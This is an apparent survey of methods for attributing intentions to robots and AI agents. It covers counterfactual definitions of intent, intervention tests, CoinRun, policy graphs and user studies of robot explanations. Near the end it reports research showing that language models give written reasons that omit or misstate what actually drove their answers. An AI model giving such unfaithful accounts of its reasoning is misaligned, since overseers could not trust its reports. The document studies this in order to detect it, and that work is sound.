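Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore consider sets of outcomes. They fix the outcomes in a set at the values the chosen action would give them, and check whether some alternative action then becomes at least as good. If both deaths would happen anyway, Louis has no reason to plant the bomb. They also require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set passes this test. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, fixing that death is enough, so Sibella's death is not part of a minimal set and counts as a side effect.

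Which effects count as intended depends on the alternatives the plan is compared with, called the reference set. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If his alternative was not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If his alternative was another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way.

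Which effects count as intended also depends on the model's variables. In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley stops only if it hits the person on the loop. Someone who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest using the single variable for an agent who can't imagine hitting the person without killing him. Closeness then depends on how the agent thinks, which someone still has to find out.

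Their definition of intending a particular outcome also requires that the agent considers the outcome possible and that no other outcome it considers possible is better.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this work but apply the comparison to particular outcomes. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent as the one it chose.

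In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money without a fire, he would have no reason to start one, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

The formal version compares two policies. The agent follows π and could have followed π̂ instead:

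E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_(Y_π|W)]

The left side is the total utility the agent expects from π. The right side is what it would expect from π̂ if the outcomes in the set Y were guaranteed to be what they would have been under π. W specifies the settings in which each guarantee applies. A setting is one way all the chance events could turn out. If π̂ is then at least as good as π, the outcomes in Y account for the agent's choice.

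Without a minimality condition, Y could also include the destruction of Alice's car, since guaranteeing both the money and the destroyed car would also make it pointless to burn the garage. Under this condition, Y and W are too large if the inequality still holds after an outcome or a setting is removed. Guaranteeing the money alone is enough to satisfy the inequality, so Y cannot include the destruction of the car.

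The settings matter when an action might fail. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. Suppose the operation works in one setting out of ten and survival is worth 1. Operating then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not operating has 0. If the patient were guaranteed to survive without surgery in the one setting where it works, not operating would also have an expected utility of 0.1, so the robot intends the patient to survive. If the patient were guaranteed to die in the other nine settings, not operating would still have an expected utility of 0, so the robot doesn't intend the patient to die, even if the operation kills the patient.

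Ward and colleagues use an app that recommends videos to show two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition. The app's software gets a reward when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the software, but the software can't influence whether this happens. The earlier definition still implies that the software intends the user to "watch" while asleep. It also implies that the software doesn't intend the user to watch while awake, because that isn't the best possible result, even though it is why the software chose the video. To avoid both faults, Ward and colleagues define intention so that an agent can intend only what its decision causes according to its own model of the world, and the outcome doesn't have to be the best one.

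Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw that chance complicates intention, and thought it more natural to say that a doctor with a 30% chance of success *hopes* to cure the patient than that the doctor *intends* to. Lawyers have reason to resist this, because people could commit crimes with a low chance of success and deny having intended them. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, sets out criteria for a definition that courts could use, one of which is that an unlikely result can still be intended.

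Ashton's other criteria, as Ward and colleagues summarise them, are that:

- the agent must have foreseen the result;
- we judge what was foreseeable from the agent's point of view;
- an agent can intend a result that it fails to achieve;
- an agent that intends a final result also intends the intermediate results that it must bring about first;
- side effects can be indirectly intended;
- an agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

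Ward and colleagues think that their definition meets all of these except the one about side effects, which they leave out on purpose. Criminal law often treats a nearly certain side effect as intended, such as the passengers' deaths when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this broader notion to two counterfactual definitions, because under a narrow one an unacceptable outcome can be dismissed as a mere side effect. Saying that the robot acted "in order to" empty the fridge means more than that it knew the fridge would be empty, so the narrow notion is the one to test here.

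The criterion about intermediate results can give the wrong answer for the coke robot. Read literally, it implies that the robot intended to empty the fridge, because no plan can avoid emptying it. Treating every landmark as an intention leads to the same mistake. Ward and colleagues describe intended intermediate results as instrumentally useful, which is better because it excludes the empty fridge, an unavoidable result that is of no use to the robot.

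### The coke plan

Ward and colleagues don't apply their definition to plans like the coke robot's, so the calculations below don't come from any of the papers. The definition covers a single decision, which here is the choice of a whole plan. A plan is worth 1 if both goal facts hold at the end and 0 if not. The fridge needs two variables, one for whether it is empty after the first step and one for whether it contains coke at the end. If it is empty after the first step and nobody refills it, it contains no coke at the end.

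The robot's actual plan, serving and then refilling, has a value of 1. A single outcome is therefore intended if guaranteeing it alone would raise the alternative plan's value from 0 to 1.

| Guaranteed outcome | Alternative: do nothing | Alternative: serve without refilling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, the guest has no drink | 0, the fridge ends up empty |
| coke served | **1** | 0, the fridge ends up empty |
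| fridge empty after the first step | 0, no drink and an empty fridge | 0, the fridge ends up empty |
| coke in the fridge at the end | 0, the guest has no drink | **1** |

The robot intends the guest to have a coke when its plan is compared with doing nothing, and it intends there to be coke in the fridge at the end when the plan is compared with serving without refilling. It doesn't intend the fridge to be empty in either comparison. Considering the empty fridge as part of a larger set of outcomes doesn't make it intended, because any set that passes the test already contains an outcome that passes without it. The verdicts are the same if plans get one point for each goal fact instead of all or nothing.

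The separate variable for space doesn't make the Ward test give a wrong result either. Guaranteeing space in the fridge doesn't get the guest a drink if the robot does nothing, and it changes nothing if the robot serves without refilling. The Ward test therefore avoids an error that occurs with both the enabler links and the definition of a means.

Oddly, if we compare the plan with doing nothing, having coke in the fridge is not one of the plan's purposes, even though it is a goal fact. There was coke in the fridge at the start, and there would still have been coke if the robot had stayed still. "The robot refilled the fridge in order to have coke in it" is true only when we compare the plan with one that leaves out the refill.

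A poorly chosen alternative can also make an intended means look like a side effect. In the version where the robot serves the coke to get paid, a robot that does nothing would earn no money even if we guaranteed that the coke was served, because it never performs GettingPaid. The right alternative is to perform GettingPaid without serving the coke. That plan fails on its own but works if we guarantee that the coke has been served, so serving the coke counts as intended. To find the purpose of a step, we have to compare the plan with one that leaves out that step and as little else as possible.

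### The coffee and water plan

The guest who ordered coffee with water has three goal facts: "coffee served", "water served" and "drink served". The robot's plan makes all three true and is worth 1. The alternative is to serve only the coffee. If "water served" were guaranteed, this alternative would be just as good as the plan, so the robot intends to serve water. "Drink served" is already true when the guest has coffee, so guaranteeing it would not improve the alternative. In this comparison, "the robot served the water in order to have served a drink" is therefore false.

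When the plan is compared with doing nothing, whether the robot intends "drink served" depends on how the model represents that fact. If "drink served" follows from either "coffee served" or "water served", guaranteeing those two makes all three goal facts true. The minimal set then contains only those two, so the robot doesn't intend "drink served". If the model instead copies the planner's action table, "drink served" is a separate effect of each action. Guaranteeing "coffee served" and "water served" while the robot does nothing then leaves "drink served" false, so the set must contain all three facts, and the robot intends all three.

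| Alternative | "Drink served" follows from coffee or water | "Drink served" is a separate effect of each action |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | not intended | intended |
| serve only the coffee | not intended | not intended |

Making the drink follow from the coffee or the water seems better, since serving coffee always means serving a drink, but this doesn't work in general. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades and the job they will bring. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the minimal set contains only the grades, and the student doesn't seem to intend to get the job. They consider this wrong and fix it by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment. The minimality condition leaves out both the drink and the job because each follows from something already in the set, whether or not anyone wanted it for its own sake.

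### What the designer has to specify

A plan, an action table and a list of goals therefore don't give every purpose statement a definite truth value. The designer of the explanation program also has to specify:

- **The alternative.** The program needs to know which other plan it is comparing with the robot's, and what happens in that plan when an action can't run.
- **The facts and their connections.** The model must specify which facts can vary separately and which follow from others. This includes treating the same fact at two different times as two variables.
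- **The value of each outcome.** A planner's goal list gives no value to a plan that achieves only some of the goals. This made no difference for the coke, but it would for Louis, whose intentions change with what he gains from each death.
- **The model that the robot used.** If the robot's action table wrongly lists an effect, the robot may have acted to achieve something that its action could never bring about. An explanation based on a corrected table would miss this.

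The person asking often indicates which alternative the action should be compared with. "Why did you refill the fridge?" suggests a comparison with serving and stopping there. A guest who asks "Why did you bring water as well as coffee?" is comparing the action with bringing only coffee. Under that comparison, "in order to have served a drink" is false in both models. "In order to have served water" is true, but the guest would learn little from it. A more useful answer would require the designer to record why the goal included water.

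## What can be said about the purposes of a robot whose plan cannot be read?

To find out why the coke robot refilled the fridge, an engineer can delete "coke in the fridge" from its goal list and run the planner again. Many robots have no goal list to edit because they run a learned policy, usually a neural network that chooses each action without writing out a plan. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function that gives the network points for good results, such as a full fridge, and a training program adjusts the network's numerical weights so that it earns more points. The finished robot can run without the reward function, using only the weights. None of them is labelled "coke in the fridge" or links the serving to the refill.

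*Towards Responsible AI* calls it straightforward to determine the intention of a BDI agent, which stores its intentions. *Active Inference* says that an end-to-end network doesn't expose, among other things, how uncertain it is or how it rated the options it didn't take.

A robot controlled by a language model can describe a plan in English and answer "why?", but a network also produces those sentences, and they may have had no part in guiding the movement. Evidence of the robot's purposes therefore has to come from its behaviour, as it does for a robot that cannot describe its plan.

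### Bringing the outcome about in advance

The definition of intention that gave the right answer for the coke plan depends on what the agent believes and values, which nobody can look up in a network's weights. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. An observer notes what the system does, guarantees one of the outcomes in advance, and watches whether the system now does something else. If it does, that outcome was intended. In symbols, the test is

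Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_(Y_π|W))

Here M is the environment, and Γ(M) is the policy π that the system follows in it. The environment on the right is the same, except that the outcomes Y are guaranteed in the settings W. Y and W have the same roles as in the belief-based definition. The observer doesn't need to know what the system values.

The observer could test the purpose of a coke robot with a learned policy by installing a fridge that restocks itself. If the robot stops fetching cans, it had been fetching them in order to have coke in the fridge. The new fridge has to be in place while the robot is still choosing what to do, because a robot that is carrying out a finished plan won't react to it.

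Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the agent always started at the left end of the level and the coin was at the right end. The trained agent collected the coin reliably, so it appeared to run right in order to get it. In 2022, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the agent. It still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't why it ran there. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin, and Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents intended to get it.

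The experiment establishes only that the coin by itself wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the end, though that is enough to reject the obvious explanation. An agent can have several reasons that are enough to make it act only when combined, so a complete test would in theory have to guarantee every relevant combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible.

### When does a change in behaviour reveal an intention?

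Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test and the belief-based definition agree under two conditions:

- The system is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility however someone changes the environment.
- It prefers its usual policy to an alternative only if the usual policy is strictly better.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the robot skips the refill once coke in the fridge is guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't make refilling any worse, because refilling would have led to coke in the fridge anyway. An optimal robot would therefore skip it only if skipping had become at least as good, which is what the belief-based definition requires. The other direction needs the second condition, because a robot that loses nothing by making an unnecessary trip could keep making it even though coke in the fridge had been its only reason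 for going.

A system can pass the behavioural test without meeting these conditions, as a thermostat does. If someone warms the room with a stove, the heating stays off, so by this test the thermostat turns on the heating in order to warm the room. But it can't adapt if someone rewires it to an air conditioner, so it isn't robustly optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and they consider the test more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent.

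The test was also tried on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so these trials are now mainly of interest for their method. In one trial, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. The apple was a useful control because it showed that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to any change in the user's message.

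Another trial had no such control. GPT-4 translated a French text containing dangerous instructions when a user asked it to. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to do what the text described, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to give the user dangerous knowledge.

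Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the added sentence named it, in which case it hadn't intended to pass on that knowledge. Or it may have known all along, and the sentence led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful, in which case it may have intended to pass the knowledge on. The trial can't distinguish between these readings because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and drew attention to the danger. Testing a second sentence that named the subject without claiming any knowledge of it would have helped. If GPT-4 had refused after that sentence too, the refusal would not have been evidence of what the translation was for.

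The same problem can arise with a robot that takes instructions in English. If told "there's already coke in the fridge", it may stop fetching cans because it takes the remark as a hint to stop. Putting a can in the fridge without telling the robot is a better test of its purpose because it avoids giving that hint.

### Estimating an intention from what the robot usually does

Often nobody can intervene, and there are only recordings of the robot at work. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, estimate intentions from such recordings with a method that requires no access to the robot's program:

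1. They describe each recorded situation with a few facts that a person can understand, such as "the robot is holding a can".
2. They count how often the robot takes each action in each situation, and how often each new situation follows. The result is a *policy graph*, with situations as points and actions as arrows between them.
3. An observer proposes a *desire*, which consists of a set of situations and an action to perform in them. For a cleaning robot, the desire to charge could be to dock when the battery is low and the charger is near.
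4. A program calculates the probability that the robot, starting from a given situation, will end up fulfilling the desire. This probability is the robot's *intention* in that situation.

The calculation adds up all the routes to the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(route) × P(a_d | last situation on the route)

Here s is the present situation, d is the desire, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation, not on how the robot got there.

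The user also sets a *commitment threshold*, a probability below which the program attributes no intention, since a 5% chance of docking is hardly enough to say that the robot intends to dock. To explain an action, the program searches for a desire above the threshold whose probability the action tends to raise. It can also count an action as a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, if the action only might raise the probability. If it finds neither, it treats the action as unintentional relative to the desires on the list.

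A longer version of this work, *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), reports tests in a cooking game where two agents put onions in a pot and deliver soup. The researchers recorded 1,500 rounds for each graph. With a threshold of 0.5 and a list of desires about cooking and serving, the method attributed an intention to one agent in one kitchen 77% of the time, and the agent had a 91% chance of fulfilling it. Its partner couldn't reach the pot or the serving counter, so the same list explained none of the partner's actions.

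The figure of 91% is less impressive than it looks. It is an average over only the situations where the probability is already above 0.5, so it could never have been lower than that. It also measures how well the graph predicts what the agent will do, not how well it explains why the agent does it.

### Two robots with the same score

Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that a high intention score may reflect how strongly the robot's choices favour an outcome, how easy the outcome is to achieve, or both.

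Suppose two robots each have one chance to pick up a can and put it in the fridge. If the can slips, it rolls out of reach, but a robot that gets hold of it always puts it in the fridge. The first robot reaches for the can 80% of the time and otherwise drives away. When it reaches, its grip holds 90% of the time. The second robot always reaches for the can, but its grip holds only 72% of the time. Both have an intention score of 0.72.

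Montese is working on a second number, the *potential intention*, which is the highest score the robot could reach if it could choose every action until it fulfils the desire.

| | Robot with the better grip | Robot with the worse grip |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the can | 80% | 100% |
| Grip holds | 90% | 72% |
| Intention | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1 × 0.72 = 0.72 |
| Potential intention | 0.90 | 0.72 |
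| Intention as a share of the potential | 80% | 100% |

Suppose two robots each have the job of restocking a fridge. One has the worse grip but does everything it can to restock the fridge. The other passes up the chance one time in five, perhaps because it is pursuing something else. If the fridge is empty one morning, the owner of the robot with the worse grip should replace its gripper, while the owner of the other may need to look at its priorities.

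*Towards Responsible AI* describes a similar comparison that also includes the worst case. P_max is the probability of reaching a goal with the best possible policy, P_min is the probability with a policy that tries to avoid the goal, and P_ag is the agent's own. The difference between P_max and P_min measures how much the agent can affect the result. The *intention quotient* places the agent between the two extremes:

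(P_ag − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If neither robot can restock the fridge without reaching for the can, P_min is 0 and the quotients are 0.8 and 1, the same as the shares in the table. The worst case matters when a result is hard to avoid. If a flatmate restocks the fridge on most days, even a robot that does nothing will usually end up with a full fridge, so P_min is high.

An agent that acts without any aim could still have a high value for either number. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues included an agent that chose its actions at random, and it had high intention scores in a few situations (less than 0.1% of the total in one kitchen) because random actions there eventually fulfilled a desire. An agent trapped beside the serving counter with soup in its hands, for example, will probably deliver the soup sooner or later. Its intention quotient might be high too, since it could also have stood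 still. Ward and colleagues' test would show that the agent does not intend to deliver the soup, because it would go on acting at random even if someone had already delivered it.

### The observer's list of desires

A high score may not justify saying "because it intended to", since the program can only select from desires that an observer has thought of. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) give an example of what can go wrong in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. They built a policy graph from 830 short recordings of a real car in city traffic and listed desires such as keeping in lane, changing lane, and stopping for pedestrians. They could attribute an intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% chance that the car would fulfil it.

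In one recording, the car is moving into a lane on its left when another vehicle cuts in without signalling, and the car brakes. When the researchers asked why it would brake then, the program's explanation was that braking furthered the lane change, since it had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Anyone watching would say that the car braked to avoid a crash, but the program couldn't give that explanation because avoiding a crash wasn't on the observer's list of desires. Montese and colleagues recognise the problem and plan to add more desires. In her 2026 paper, Montese imagines a similar scene in which the explanation is that the car stopped because of a high intention to avoid collisions. Getting that explanation would only require a change to the observer's list, since the car's movement would be the same.

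The increase of 0.008 should at least have been a warning, and a program could be designed to give no purpose when the increase is so small. Large scores can also mislead. One of the unsafe desires on the list was to ignore a stop sign, which the car fulfilled by doing anything other than braking or stopping near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light. The program attributed this intention to the car 3.2% of the time, with a 90.2% chance of fulfilment. But a driver has to notice a sign to ignore it on purpose, and a car that had failed to detect the sign would have had the same score.

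The coke robot shows why adding more desires doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the robot always serves a waiting guest from a fridge with one can in it. One observer could propose that the robot desires to serve the coke, and another that it desires to empty the fridge. Both desires get the same score, because the robot fulfils them by taking the same can in the same situation. An observer who lists only the second desire will get a confident but false explanation.

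The CoinRun agent would pass in the same way. In its training levels, "collect the coin" and "reach the end of the level" always came true together, so a policy graph of those levels would give both a high score. Researchers had to move the coin to separate the two. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that policy graphs cannot answer questions about what the agent would otherwise have done, since such questions need more than statistical knowledge. They also warn that attributing intent to opaque agents can be dangerous, but defend the practice as useful when people can check how reliable it is. A high score supports a prediction such as "from here, the robot will probably put a can in the fridge", but saying that the robot acts "in order to" put it there requires evidence from an intervention.

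Explanations can draw on the robot's reward function instead of an observer's guesses. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain a self-driving car's decisions by going back to just before an action and simulating many ways the traffic could have continued. They then compare average rewards, such as travel time and the absence of collisions, between runs with and without the action. If the main difference is travel time, the program generates the explanation that the car changed lanes to reach its goal sooner. The program ranks differences by size, whether they are gains or losses, so the explanation has to distinguish between them. Otherwise, it could present a drawback of changing lanes as the purpose.

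This method works well for a car whose planner actually chooses using those rewards. For a learned policy, it could lead to the same mistake as in CoinRun. Training was meant to teach that agent to collect the coin, so an explanation based on the reward would name the coin as its purpose.

### When a language model states the reason

A language model can produce a reason in its own words, so it doesn't need an observer's list. For robots, the easiest reasons to check are those about recorded events. Love and colleagues could judge whether their home robot's explanations named the true root cause because they knew what had gone wrong in each case. When the language model itself chooses the action, there may be no such record to compare its answer with. Montese leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that include language models, because these models learn to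 predict the next word and the causal link between their inputs and outputs is hard to rely on.

Some of the most direct measurements come from written questions, not from robots. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether it appeared in the model's written reasoning. On average, it appeared in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The percentages may not hold for a robot built today, since newer models have replaced both. But the experiment shows that a fluent and sensible account can leave out what decided the answer.

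Another 2025 study from Anthropic, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, looked inside a model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the one. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. A robot asked why it refilled the fridge could likewise give a good reason that played no part in its plan.

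What a robot's language model writes before acting can be better evidence than what it writes afterwards, but only if the text affects the action. Suppose the model writes "The fridge is empty, so fetch a can", and a controller carries out the instruction. An engineer can check two things separately:

- Does the instruction control the movement? If the engineer replaces "fetch a can" with "wait", the robot should wait.
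- Does the stated reason control the instruction? If the engineer shows the model a full fridge, it should no longer write "fetch a can".

A robot can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose it writes "fetch a can" after every drink it serves, whether or not the fridge is empty. It then follows its own instructions but gives a false reason for them.

If both checks succeed in situations like the one in question, the robot may offer its own reason as an explanation: "I fetched a can to restock the fridge." The checks should include a control, such as a change to the kitchen unrelated to the coke, because a model that changes its answer after any disturbance would otherwise seem to pass. They also need repeating after each model update, since the new version may behave the same way but reason differently.

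Without such checks, the explanation should keep to what the robot did and what it usually does: "The robot served the coke and then put a new can in the fridge. It has done this after 46 of the last 50 drinks." If the model has generated a reason, the explanation can include it as something the model wrote: "The robot's language model wrote that the fridge was empty when it was asked for a reason."

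## What do people understand when a robot explains itself by its purpose?

A guest who hears that the robot refilled the fridge "in order to have coke in it" can't inspect the goal list or run the planner again, so she will probably interpret the sentence as she would if it were about a person. Since the 1990s, the psychologist Bertram Malle has studied how people explain each other's behaviour, and his theory has shaped much of the research on how robots should explain themselves.

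### Reasons and causes

In Malle's account, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, such as a wet floor that made someone trip. They usually explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons, which are the beliefs and desires the agent acted on. Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* lists two more kinds of explanation from Malle's theory, and the coke robot can illustrate all four.

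| Kind of explanation | What it cites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | what produced an unintentional event | The robot dropped the can because the can was wet. |
| Reason | a belief or desire the agent acted on | The robot refilled the fridge because it wanted coke in there. |
| Causal history of reasons | where the reasons came from | The robot refilled the fridge because its owner had told it to keep coke in stock. |
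| Enabling factor | what allowed the action to succeed | The robot managed to refill the fridge because there was a spare can. |

An enabling factor explains how an action succeeded, not why anyone attempted it. Lindner and Olz's "enables" sentences come close to citing enabling factors, which may be why "the empty fridge enables refilling it" is an unsatisfying answer to a "why" question.

People can also give a reason without words such as "believed" or "wanted". "It refilled the fridge because it thought the fridge was empty" and "It refilled the fridge because the fridge was empty" can express the same reason, although the second mentions only a fact about the fridge. A listener who already thinks of the refill as intentional will probably take that fact to be something the robot knew and acted on. Leaving out mental words therefore doesn't stop people from inferring mental states.

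In 1997, Malle and Joshua Knobe identified what people require to call a behaviour intentional. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) summarises the conditions: the agent must want an outcome, believe that the action leads to it, intend to perform the action, have the skill to do so, and be aware of what it is doing. Someone who calls the refill intentional in this everyday sense may therefore be crediting the robot with awareness as well as a goal.

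In 2017, Maartje de Graaf and Malle proposed that robots explain themselves as people do, giving reasons for their intentional actions and causes for accidents. They argued that people already interpret robots in terms of beliefs and desires, so explanations in those terms will make more sense to them than a printed decision tree. To do this, a robot has to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents. Thellman and de Graaf add that it also has to identify the specific desire that led to an action, because a desire that the action could satisfy doesn't explain the action unless it led to it.

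The coke robot could easily classify dropping a can as an accident. Emptying the fridge is harder to classify. The planner predicted it, so it is not an accident, but the robot did not set out to do it either.

### Do people explain robots as they explain people?

Thellman and colleagues showed 90 university students eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a person in the pictures shown to 47 of the students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. The students rated each behaviour on seven-point scales.

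On average, the students rated the behaviour as about equally intentional for the person (4.14) and the robot (4.16). They thought the robot had slightly less control (4.08 compared with 4.61). They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each behaviour, and most of these ratings didn't differ significantly between the person and the robot. Of the 12 that did, nine concerned goals or personality.

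Students found a goal less plausible as the cause of a fantastic cake when a robot had made it than when a person had (5.8 compared with 6.4), but more plausible as the cause of a burnt one (2.3 compared with 1.4). Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more inclined than humans to do undesirable things on purpose. They contradict themselves on this point, however. In the results section they report that students rated three of the robot's four negative behaviours as less intentional than the person's, but in the discussion they report the opposite, which fits the goal ratings.

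A less worrying possibility is that the students were less sure about the robot's intentions than about the person's. Almost everyone assumes that a person who burns a cake does so by accident and that a person who bakes a good one meant to. Uncertainty would move both of the robot's ratings towards the middle of the scale, and the students did agree slightly less about the robot than about the person.

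A larger limitation of the study is that participants never saw a robot do anything. Some of the captions also already attribute a mental state. Anyone who accepts that "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" also accepts that Ellis is trying to deceive someone, so the similar ratings may partly reflect how people read such sentences.

De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, studied how people explain what robots do. According to Thellman and de Graaf, the work shows that people spontaneously use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans. These explanations are better evidence about mental-state inferences than people's answers when asked whether a robot has beliefs, because the answers don't always match how people talk. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, note that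 someone may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny, when asked, that it has a mind.

Such a person needn't be confused. People who watch a Donald Duck cartoon understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks without thinking that he exists. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can likewise ascribe beliefs to a robot to predict its behaviour without thinking the beliefs are real, and that few studies have tried to find out whether people do think they are real. A guest could therefore accept "the robot wanted coke in the fridge" as a convenient way of speaking.

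People who accept an explanation worded in terms of purpose might not choose that wording themselves. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2014 study by Brian Fiala and colleagues in which people could describe a robot either as having "identified the location of the box" or as having known it. They preferred the description without the mental word. People's willingness to accept purpose wording when a researcher offers it is therefore weak evidence that they would miss it if it were left out.

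### Which explanations do people prefer?

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, ran one of the larger experiments on this question. They first showed 54 people short animations of traffic from 14 scenarios and asked them to explain what one of the vehicles did. Different instructions encouraged different kinds of explanation:

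- *Teleological*: why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal.
- *Mechanistic*: how the situation influenced the car.
- *Counterfactual*: what would have to change for the car to act differently.

Another 382 people then rated the explanations and judged the teleological ones significantly better than the counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to them to be about purposes, the higher they tended to rate its quality and trustworthiness. People were also just as likely to mention mental states when they thought a machine was driving as when they thought a human was.

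This is good evidence that people like to hear about purposes, even a machine's, but weaker evidence for purpose wording over factual wording. The clearest difference was between teleological and counterfactual explanations, and raters also preferred mechanistic explanations to counterfactual ones. The same raters judged how purposeful and how good each explanation was, so liking an explanation may have made it seem more purposeful. The people who wrote the explanations had inferred the car's purpose from watching it, and raters could still have rated a wrong guess highly.

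The result for counterfactuals matters for Lindner and Olz's demander test, which in the refill example amounts to "if there had been coke in the fridge, the robot wouldn't have needed to refill it". Gyevnar and colleagues asked for counterfactuals of this kind, such as "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped". They point out that changing the action instead, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians", conveys the car's reason.

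Listeners might prefer the version that changes the action, but that version can suggest a purpose the robot didn't have. For example, "If the robot hadn't served the coke, the fridge wouldn't be empty" is true, but it suggests that the robot wanted an empty fridge.

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked when people want an explanation. They surveyed 33 people from universities about a kitchen robot that does something unexpected. In one scenario, someone asks the robot to put the cups from the table in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, although the table is closer. Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation.

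Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If a participant had a 50% chance of wanting one, an extra point would raise it to about 77%. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from 120 answers by a small group, but it makes sense that people rarely want an explanation for something they expected.

Participants also rated the usefulness of six explanations for each surprising action, from 1 to 5.

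| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| the key facts about the situation | 4.38 |
| the key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| only the surprising action | 1.53 |

Explanations that gave the overall goal did almost as badly as those that merely repeated the action. Someone who has just asked the robot to clear the table already knows that it is trying to do so. She doesn't know that the dishwasher door is closed, or that the robot has to open it before its hands are full. Fox and colleagues warn against answers that are true of nearly every step in a plan, and the overall goal is such an answer.

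This result is weaker evidence for preferring facts to purposes than it seems. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good explanation should state both the relevant facts and the intention behind the confusing action, such as opening the dishwasher. Their finding that a purpose was useless on its own applies only to distant purposes. A guest surprised by the coke robot would probably learn less from "to keep the kitchen stocked" than from "the fridge was empty, so I'm putting a new coke in".

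They also wrote a program based on these findings. It keeps a list of the actions a user expects after each action, explains any action that isn't on the list, and then adds that action to avoid repeating the explanation. They demonstrated the program in a simulated household but didn't test whether its explanations helped anyone.

### An explanation for Alberto's family

People may also prefer explanations that fit their situation. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that records events and their causes for a robot in a retirement home. When someone asks a question, the program finds the matching event and estimates whether the person is a resident, a relative or a technician. A language model then turns the recorded causes into an answer for that person.

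The researchers wrote 12 questions and had the language model answer each in four versions, which differed in what the model had received besides the recorded causes. Thirty people, mostly technical staff at a university department, chose the version they preferred.

| Information given to the language model | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| causes only | 6.39% |
| causes and the question | 5.56% |
| causes and the listener's role | 16.11% |
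| causes, the question and the listener's role | 71.94% |

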